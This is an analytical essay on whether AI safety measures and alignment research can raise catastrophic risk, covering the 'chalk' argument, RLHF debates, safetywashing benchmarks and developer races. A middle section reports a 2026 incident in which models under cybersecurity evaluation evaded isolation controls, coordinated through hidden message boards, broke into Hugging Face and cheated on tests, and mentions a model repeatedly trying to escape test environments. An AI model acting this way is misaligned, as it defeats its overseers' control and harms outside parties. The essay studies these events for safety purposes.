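If the danger never ends and the chance of failure stays constant above zero, AI fails sooner or later. A safety measure that doubles the average wait from two years to four only delays that failure, while the possible damage keeps growing. The measure then does a great deal of harm, like chalk that lets a climber get higher before an inevitable fall.

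If the danger ends after three years, failure is no longer certain. The measure raises the chance of avoiding failure from 12.5% to 42%, which outweighs the greater damage from late failures. If the danger lasts a fourth year, the greater damage outweighs the benefit, although the measure still raises the chance of avoiding failure from 6% to 32%. So even when failure is uncertain, the measure helps only if it raises the chance of avoiding failure enough to make up for the worse failures that remain.

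The last row includes every failure. The measure halves each year's chance of failure without changing the damage a failure that year would cause, so it halves the total over any fixed period.

Counting only the first failure makes sense if nothing comes after it, because everyone is dead or people have stopped building AI. Suppose each failure has some chance of ending AI development permanently. Over four years, the safety measure does harm only if that chance is above about 91%. With no end date, it does harm at any chance above zero, because the enormous failures of the distant future outweigh everything else.

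Whether a safety measure helps therefore depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as a hazard, which is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. It cites an AI Futures Project example with a 75% chance of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff. If a safety measure halved the hazard in every month of that takeoff, the chance would fall to 50%. If the measure also made the takeoff last twice as long, the chance would return to 75%. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

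In a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a much longer period, asking whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. Over 3,000 years, a 0.1% chance of failure each year gives a 95% chance of at least one failure. Failure therefore looks nearly certain on that scale, but someone deciding what to do about AI this decade can reasonably hope that people will have better methods long before then.

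### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three families, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, not just that safety measures make disasters rarer, because a longer wait for the next disaster is what the argument warns about. In the example, suppose the yearly failure chance starts at 50% and halves every year. The expected damage at the first failure is then about 2.5, compared with 6 if the chance stays at 50%, and there is a 29% chance that AI never fails.

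Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, for three reasons. The first is that bottlenecks limit how reliable any safety measure can be, because each one depends on fallible people, regulations, code or switches. In the example, if the failure chance halves each year only until it reaches 1% and then stays there, the expected damage at the first failure rises from about 2.5 to about 6,200. However, more than nine-tenths of that damage comes from failures over a century away, so the reply depends on the assumption that AI will still be getting more dangerous by then.

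They also argue that perfection gets harder the closer you get to it. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. This is a good objection to promises of perfect safety, but a team that needs to get through a limited period may not need perfection, as the three-year case shows.

Their remaining answer responds to the hope that stronger AI will help make AI safe. Even if AI's power to protect and its power to harm stay balanced on average, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage when AI is stronger. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing more powerful. Superman may usually be ahead, but the later Luthor gets the upper hand, the greater the disaster.

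Mitigation means limiting the damage once AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think the same three problems apply, and add a fourth, which is that a mitigation measure may make the date of failure less predictable, so that some failures come earlier and others later. If damage grows with the square of the time before failure, a certain failure in year five causes 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year two or year eight causes 34 on average.

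Cappelen and colleagues make an important exception for measures that also reduce the damage when a failure happens. Handles fixed to a cliff let a climber get higher, but she can also grab one on the way down, and they accept that adding such handles could be a great idea. In the case with no end date, a measure that halves the chance of failure would also have to cut the damage from each failure by about 79% to break even. That is a large reduction, though limiting what an AI system can reach might achieve it for some kinds of failure.

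Holists object to judging a safety measure by the first failure. One version of their view also counts the good that AI does before it fails. In the case with no end date, the measure delays failure by two years on average but adds 22 units of damage. To make up for this, each extra year of AI would have to do 11 times as much good as a first-year failure does damage. Cappelen and colleagues think nobody can be confident about such a calculation, since a powerful AI might cure cancer or create a horrific virus.

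Another version uses an example from Cappelen and colleagues. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times as large, but you should clearly still save it. They agree, but reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that losing the village might lead the town to take precautions. They add that AI that looks safe may attract money and become dangerous sooner.

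The reply about precautions is reasonable, but it changes the argument so that safety measures do harm only if they prevent a small failure that people would have learned from. Whether people learn from small failures depends on people and institutions, so no premise about the first failure can settle it.

### When the damage has a maximum

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues concede that the argument is limited if the damage has a maximum. A climber already high enough to die from a fall gains nothing by falling sooner. They doubt that the damage from AI has such a maximum, because AI could torture people forever as well as kill them, though whether that is realistic is a separate dispute.

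If extinction is the worst case, the damage a failure could do may reach its maximum before long. The smallest event counted as a failure kills 10,000 people, and killing everyone alive would be about 800,000 times as bad. If the damage doubled every year, it would grow from that minimum to extinction in just under 20 years.

The argument can still hold if the damage from a failure has a maximum. In the case with no end date, suppose damage stops growing once it reaches 9 units in the third year. The safety measure then raises the expected damage at the first failure from 3.75 to 6.06 units, compared with 6 to 28 without the maximum. Once the possible damage has reached its maximum, delaying the failure further doesn't make it worse and gives everyone more years of life before it.

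The argument therefore has little force for people who think the next generation of AI could kill everyone, since a later failure could hardly be worse. It has the most force for those who think AI is fairly harmless now, will become vastly more dangerous, and cannot be made safe in time.

### What other people have made of the argument

*Philosophical Studies* published Cappelen and colleagues' paper in July 2025, but the University of Hong Kong's record of it shows no citations in Scopus, a large index of academic literature. Philosophers have replied to the companion paper instead. Svarc, of the consultancy Arb Research, argues that the companion paper does not show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, a final catastrophe is far from certain, though smaller accidents could still be very likely.

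In a short LessWrong thread on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader who had proposed alignment methods called the argument an excellent point and admitted that those methods were vulnerable to it. But the same reader observed that people were rushing ahead even without any promising method. That is a problem for the premise that safety measures lead to more powerful AI, because if people are going ahead anyway, the measures may make little difference to how powerful AI becomes.

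Another reader, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that the main safety measure people were calling for was a halt to AI development. A halt is more like talking the climber down than handing her chalk. AI would not grow more powerful during a halt, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one. Cappelen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by listing a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument.

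### Whether small failures teach caution

Cappelen and colleagues respond to the hope that people will learn from failures by arguing that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. They conclude this too quickly, because a measure that postpones each failure also reduces the number of failures in a given period. They also admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that a large first failure would end all climbing but a mild one would not.

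In the companion paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat accidents as one way for humanity to arrive at a ban. Small accidents are likely but rarely persuade anyone, and accidents large enough to be persuasive are less likely. But an accident's effect doesn't depend only on its size. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and they say that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island, which injured no one. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and if developers could not easily have prevented it by adjusting the system.

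The AI industry had an accident of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research systems. They were largely trying to cheat on the test. Almost all the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

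Smaller signs had been appearing for two months. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in a shared software service, and later that month an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI's security staff fixed a known vulnerability, rebuilt the service and resumed testing, but those in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

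Of everything in this episode, that repair comes closest to a safety measure that made the later failure larger. It fixed the visible damage and let the tests continue, but it did not change why the agents broke the rules, and they then did something worse. Leaving the hole open would hardly have been safer, though. The better choice was to stop testing until someone understood what had happened.

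OpenAI may have missed an even earlier chance. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the company took a misaligned internal model offline for months after the model kept trying to break out of its test environments. OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better and added other protections, but thezvi thinks the company never addressed the cause of the behavior.

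These repairs suggest a narrower argument about chalk that I find more convincing than the original. The faults that developers find most easily are often the least dangerous. If they fix only those, they remove the small failures that might have alarmed people and leave the large ones as likely as before.

The July break-in did alarm people. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and put much more computing power into monitoring. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down autonomous systems, according to TechTarget's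 *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*.

So OpenAI learned more from the large incident than from the small ones, but it has since released Astra, the model it was preparing at the time. Researchers told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied.

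*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that shares MIRI's view of the danger, helps explain the muted response. According to the post, an event leads to effective action only if it is sudden and surprising, makes a strong impression, and turns people against further AI development. People must also blame AI for it, and somebody must have a policy ready. The break-in was sudden, and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. But it disrupted few people's lives, and people could treat it as a reason to buy better defenses, perhaps ones that use AI. Even enormous harm may not be enough. The post puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million, and says society has done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

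Yudkowsky and Soares expect any clear warning to come from an AI much less capable than a superintelligence, so the lessons may not carry over to one. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book, that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and leave people time to shut it down.

The break-in killed nobody, so it falls far short of what Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure, and an accident that killed 10,000 people might well provoke a ban. Still, the break-in is a bad sign for anyone who would leave AI less safe in the hope that an early failure will stop its development. In the four-year example, that plan works only if each failure has a more than 91% chance of ending development, but the most serious incident so far led only to a delay.

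People can also learn from small failures without making them more likely. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than two months after the first message. If it had detected what the agents were doing in May, the company would have learned of the problem when the agents had done little more than leave each other notes.

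## Whether alignment research hastens unfriendly AI

Cappelen and colleagues worry that safety measures give AI time to grow more powerful before it fails. A more direct worry is that alignment research helps people build powerful AI sooner, including people who care little about safety. In the risk formula, this effect is part of q′, the danger from everyone except the careful team. Others may use the findings to build stronger AI. The research may also make AI pleasant and reliable enough to sell, and the income then pays for stronger AI.

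### Dai's case against open research

Wei Dai worried mainly that dangerous knowledge would spread. In March 2012, in the comments under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong post on strategy, he discussed working on the safer problems in Friendly AI publicly and keeping the dangerous ones private. He doubted that anyone could separate the two, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe, and hard to stop once the work has momentum. The problems also lead into one another. To work out what humanity would want on reflection, researchers need a theory of what a preference is. That leads to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and then to the question of how to reason about unproved mathematical facts. He also thought that as more people joined in, some would leak dangerous results or publish them to advance their academic careers.

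Dai's own behavior illustrated his argument. He had come to think that research on decision theory might be dangerous, but he was having trouble stopping. The next year he planned to attend one of the institute's workshops anyway, because he was curious where the others would take the subject.

Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, and that Yudkowsky wanted a small team working in private. Dai thought a private team would be dangerous too. He argued in 2013 that a team would have to get most of the way to a general AI before it could start on many of the problems specific to Friendliness, and that those problems would then take a long time, during which somebody could steal its nearly finished AI. He also thought that gathering 10 to 50 of the world's best researchers would probably spur competitors to work faster.

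A defender of the institute suggested security like the Manhattan Project's. Dai answered that attackers have the advantage in information security, so a team has to spend much more to protect its secrets than others spend to steal them. The Manhattan Project is also a poor example, since Soviet spies stole its bomb design.

The blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) tells a similar story about publishing. A careful Dr. Good discovers the basic principles of AI and publishes them online, but puts off building a superintelligence until the safety work is done. A careless Dr. Amoral downloads the principles and switches on a superintelligence at once. Dr. Good's caution achieves nothing because the most careless reader can launch first. The story is about AI research in general, so it counts against alignment research only to the extent that Dai was right that the two overlap.

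Yudkowsky was unconvinced that anyone could reasonably have expected his work to do more harm than good. He wrote that many good deeds achieve nothing, but that complete backfires are rare, which is why they make the news. He accepted that AI research was an exception, though it had taken him years to see this. Dai replied that practically every AI researcher is unconvinced that their own work is harmful, so Yudkowsky's confidence shouldn't reassure anyone else. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that his research was harmful.

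### Nesov's reply

Dai thought open research was worthwhile only if it had a significant chance of producing a Friendly AI before somebody built an unfriendly one. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor who worked on these problems, agreed that the chance was tiny but still wanted the research to go ahead. He argued that it might raise the risk of disaster within some number of years but lower the risk of never building a Friendly AI.

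As I recall, Nesov put the risk of never succeeding at about 95% if people did the research before whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) and 97% if they didn't. On these figures, the research raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%, a large relative improvement.

Dai answered that this sacrificed other routes to a good outcome. People might first emulate brains or make humans more intelligent, which would give them a much better chance of building AI safely. If open research leads to an unfriendly AI before then, they lose that chance.

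Some invented numbers show where the two disagreed. Suppose that without open research the world has a 60% chance of lasting until the second try. With it, the world has a 2.5% chance of succeeding early and only a 50% chance of reaching the second try. If w is the chance that a second try succeeds, the total chance of success is

0.6w without the research, and 0.025 + 0.5w with it

If w is 5%, these come to 3% and 5%, which match Nesov's figures. If w is 40%, they come to 24% and 22.5%, and the research does harm. The two are equal when w is 25%. Nesov expected the second try to have only a tiny chance, because he thought the risk of unfriendly AI would keep rising and that a careful project would struggle to win that race too.

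Another commenter objected to accepting a fairly predictable loss in the near future for an unpredictable gain in the distant future. This is a serious problem for Nesov's argument, since the two-point difference between his figures is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

Nesov also suggested starting in the open and closing the project later. Open work could develop the theory, show when a private team knew enough to begin, and persuade talented mathematicians to join that team. He thought it was too early to stop working openly because the existing theory was, in his word, "nil". Dai pointed out that a research community doesn't disband when its founders ask it to. He argued that the institute would have to stop encouraging open work well before the private project began, and that the right time would depend largely on how many people had already joined.

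### Christiano's exchange rate

In his 2013 discussion with Dai, Paul Christiano proposed comparing how much an intervention speeds up the start of serious safety work with how much it speeds up the arrival of AI. He leaned towards accepting one that sped up safety work twice as much as AI, and called ten times as much a clear win. He had thought even 1.1 times would be a big win until Carl Shulman persuaded him to raise the threshold.

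Suppose that without any intervention, serious safety work would begin in 15 years and powerful AI would arrive in 30, leaving 15 years for the work. The table shows what happens if an intervention brings AI forward by one year.

| Safety work starts sooner by | AI arrives sooner by | Years of serious safety work before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1.1 years | 1 year | 15.1 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 16 |
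| 10 years | 1 year | 24 |

Any ratio above 1 to 1 adds time for safety work, so a higher threshold needs another reason. One reason is that people lose a year of everything else, including time to improve governments or make people more intelligent, and a year of life if the AI kills them. If a year of safety work is worth v and a year's earlier arrival costs c in these other ways, the intervention helps when

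S / A > 1 + c/v

where S and A are the years by which safety work and AI come sooner. A threshold of 2 to 1 means that the other losses from a year's earlier arrival matter as much as a year of safety work. A threshold of 10 to 1 means they matter nine times as much.

Christiano thought Dai would call the intervention a loss at any ratio. Dai's reason was that safety techniques depend on how an AI works, so people can do little in advance. Each time someone invented a more capable kind of AI, careful developers would have to stop and make it safe while careless ones deployed it. If early safety work is worth almost nothing, v is close to zero and no realistic ratio is high enough.

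Some years of safety work are also probably more valuable than others. Christiano himself later said that most effective safety work would happen once people had systems much closer to being dangerous. Starting the work ten years earlier would therefore add ten of the less valuable years, so simply counting years overstates the benefit.

### The dispute over human feedback

The most important test of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to write answers that people prefer. OpenAI was using it in 2019 when a reversed sign caused its model to learn to write obscene text. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He hoped to build on it with methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone.

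RLHF also makes a chatbot more helpful and less offensive, which customers want. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

That same month, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. People learn more about how a method fails by building and studying it than by arguing about it. The more ambitious methods he favored also need a way to learn from expensive human judgments.

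He did not think RLHF had sped AI up much. In his view, training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their income. Safety researchers were also a small share of the people improving AI. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made him one of the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten, and that this work might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

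Christiano also thought that AI development would partly catch up after a delay. If nobody made models useful, people would underestimate them for longer and then invest faster when they found out what the models could do. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* replied that it would be better if people then decided not to rush. I agree, but a safety researcher who holds back a technique can't make that choice for companies.

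Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found Christiano's view of RLHF hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but Habryka turned out to be counting all investment in AI, including spending inside companies such as Google. Habryka put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, and Christiano accepted an increase of 2–5% on it.

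Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had brought general AI forward. Christiano thought it was one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16, because he expected much of the new money to go to projects aimed directly at general AI and feared that Google and Microsoft would now race each other.

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's estimate, it brought AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. To be worthwhile, it would have to bring serious safety work forward by 8 to 16 weeks at a ratio of 2 to 1, or by 40 to 80 weeks at 10 to 1. If Christiano's own work brought AI forward by a few days, as he estimates, even the 10 to 1 ratio requires only about a month. RLHF could conceivably have met the higher requirements, since Christiano's team was working on it for language models years before ChatGPT, but nobody knows how much later others would have done the same safety research.

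One commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right on both points, but his defense limits the benefit of his work as well as the harm. If a company would have developed RLHF a year later, his work hastened its commercial use by at most a year and gave safety researchers at most an extra year to study it.

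The commenters also looked for evidence of how much RLHF improved the product. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on highly rated answers and a later version with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. The later version may also have had other improvements. One commenter thought RLHF might help mainly by reducing bad answers, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

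Habryka found support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. It is hard to say who was right without knowing how Microsoft trained Sydney.

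Habryka has the better argument about why RLHF was valuable to companies, because a product that is usually good can be impossible to sell if it sometimes insults people. But even his estimate for ChatGPT is under four months. Two of Christiano's concessions may matter more. He thought the strongest case against his work was that people worried about safety had helped train language models at all, by any method. He had also expected the more ambitious methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so safety researchers would have lost less by waiting than he had believed.

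### Alignment that companies pay for

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has used a house-cleaning robot as an example of why alignment matters commercially. Getting the robot to clean as well as a human cleaner is essentially an alignment problem, and nobody will want to use it until somebody solves that problem. Garfinkel found this encouraging because companies have a strong financial reason to work on alignment and can't get far without it.

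A 2021–22 research proposal on how mediocre AI safety work might increase existential risk used the same example as a warning. If poor alignment is what keeps a robot off the market, a partial solution lets the company sell it. The company can then spend the profits on more capable systems, for which the partial solution may not be good enough. OpenAI, which had made RLHF a commercial success, also developed the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

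The proposal's writer wanted to interview people at alignment organizations in confidence and then publish five yes-or-no answers about each one:

- whether it has a process for managing accidental harm
- whether anyone independent has checked that process
- whether it has ever cut a project short as a result
- whether dangerous capabilities were the reason
- whether the interviewers believe that its work does more good than harm

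The writer belonged to the field and expected to judge it too leniently, so planned to have outsiders check the results. These answers would not measure how much anyone had accelerated AI. An organization that had never stopped a project might have had no reason to stop one, or might never have looked for a reason.

The physicist Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that alignment work can do harm even if it succeeds in making AI obedient, because of the power a superintelligence gives to whoever uses it. He thinks there may be a cheap and easy way to kill most of humanity, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", such as an engineered virus that spreads like measles and is as lethal as Ebola. The understanding of nature needed to cure diseases would also make a superintelligence good at finding such recipes, much as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.

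A company can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and open-source groups will want models with fewer restrictions. Restrictions are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars to make a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. So alignment brings superintelligence closer by making it easier to sell, but does little to protect the world from what other people do with it.

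RLHF is Nielsen's main example of an alignment technique that has sped up AI. He concluded from the debate over Christiano's post that alignment techniques will keep doing so, because they make each more powerful system acceptable to customers, governments and the media. In a postscript from June 2025, he wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, and that he had never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

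Nielsen advises people to work on kinds of safety that companies have little reason to pay for, such as better governance, defenses against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. He suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

This advice is more convincing than the accusation. If companies will always pay for alignment, they will replace a researcher who leaves, and AI will arrive at about the same time. The researcher could still do more good elsewhere, but that is a weaker criticism than saying their work does harm. To show harm, Nielsen must show that alignment researchers were hard to replace. That may be true of the people who first made RLHF work, but it is less likely of someone who joins a large team today.

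Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in control of the world, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making it safe, and that companies would do that part anyway. Byrnes's objection is strong if, as Yudkowsky once expected, the first superintelligence will determine the world's future. In that case, a Friendly AI in the strict sense might stop others from using a recipe for ruin, while an AI that merely obeys its owner might not. Nielsen's argument is stronger if several groups have powerful AI and none can control the others.

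### Safety tests that measure capability

If a safety test mostly measures how capable a model is, a developer can improve the score without making anything safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how common this is. The researchers combined 26 chat models' scores on ordinary ability tests into a single capabilities score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking in capability. In the table, 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

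| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people should prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
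| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting tricks that get a model to break its rules | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Weapons knowledge | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so several of these safety tests correlated with capability at least as strongly as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

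Sometimes the choice of formula alone makes a measure of calibration track accuracy too. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%. The correlation was 20.1% for a measure that left accuracy out.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains a model to do, so their high figures support the critics who found RLHF hard to separate from making AI more useful. But the study compared different models, and a larger model may do better on both kinds of test because it is larger. So the figures don't show that alignment research makes models more capable. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test a model's abilities before and after applying an alignment technique.

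Later studies mostly support the warning about benchmarks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy but −59.9% with honesty, so larger models were, if anything, more likely to lie under pressure.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, and the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. In one widely used bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can get this wrong because it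 is biased or because it reasons badly. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, were exceptions and measured something distinct.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how researchers score it. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether they were unsafe. The usual score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records a model correctly recognized correlated at only 0.16. The usual score is also easy to exploit, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models. In separate fictional scenarios, models that did better on tests of general and scientific knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across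 21 models.

Researchers disagree about whether safety is a single property. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 alignment behaviors and found that models good at some tended to be good at the others. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reexamined the tests in Ren and colleagues' data that did not track capability and found that, apart from the jailbreak tests, many were only weakly correlated with one another. Test design may explain part of the difference. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to agree even when they cover different subjects, so testing 37 behaviors in one framework could make them look more closely related than they are.

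### Which kinds of alignment work spill over most

Safety work can speed up AI development even if it correlates only weakly with capability. Training a model to resist jailbreaks gives rivals little help in building a more intelligent one, but it may let a company sell its model to banks and schools. Ren and colleagues' figures provide little information about this commercial effect, which mattered most in the dispute over ChatGPT.

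RLHF and methods for supervising stronger AI are likely to have the most spillover, because they can make a model better at its work and easier to sell. They can still be worth developing, since a method that brings AI forward by a week and safety work by a year passes even Christiano's stricter test. But their developers have to compare the two effects, and can't assume the work is harmless because its purpose is safety.

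Dai considered the institute's research on decision theory and mathematical uncertainty dangerous. Another commenter doubted this, at least for the institute's work on how an AI can reason about itself, which seemed more relevant to keeping an AI's goals stable than to making it intelligent. So far the doubter looks closer to the truth. As a commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* pointed out, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from Google researchers doing ordinary work on language. Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced the practice of first training the transformer to predict large amounts of text, and that work had no connection with alignment either.

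Dai thought that research on consciousness, ethics and the methods of philosophy would not, as far as anyone could tell, shorten the time to powerful AI. Its results are hard to turn into a product, so companies are also unlikely to pay for much of it.

It is harder to tell whether experiments that deliberately produce dangerous behavior hasten unfriendly AI. Christiano wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of the failures that might one day kill people, such as a model that behaves well until it can safely cheat. A commenter replied that the most realistic example would need many of the same abilities as the dangerous system, so building it would advance those abilities. Planting a fault in an existing model avoids most of this problem, but researchers learn less about how such a fault would arise by itself.

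Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. Flattery is a good candidate, since it got worse as models became more capable. Research on reducing it may also have little commercial spillover, because customers who like being told they are right won't pay much for a model that disagrees with them.

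## How a race between developers changes the comparison

A team's decision not to build a superintelligence keeps the world safe from one only if nobody else is building one. If several other developers are, staying out leaves the result to them. Joining the race may let the team finish ahead of a more reckless developer, but it may also make every rival hurry.

Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first and a 60% chance of failing if it does, while its rivals fail 80% of the time. Its entry lowers the total risk from 80% to 76%. But if the rivals skip tests because they now have one more competitor, and their failure rate rises to 85%, the total risk returns to 80%.

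An early outline by Shulman and Armstrong explains why rivals might take such risks. The winner would get most of the benefits of being first, while a disaster would threaten everyone. They had governments in mind, and expected the ones most optimistic or cavalier about risk to be the most likely to lead. If so, a careful team that wins probably keeps a worse-than-average developer from winning. Companies face the same pressure on a smaller scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

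### The model in Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

c − s

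and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' AIs do no harm.

A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, differences in skill usually decide the race, and cutting precautions achieves little. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking more risk than the others.

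Teams also differ from a charity in what they want. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, but as e rises to 1 it comes to see a rival's safe and successful AI as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Both start at the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.5. At that level, neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster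 is 50%.

With any number of competing teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
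| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

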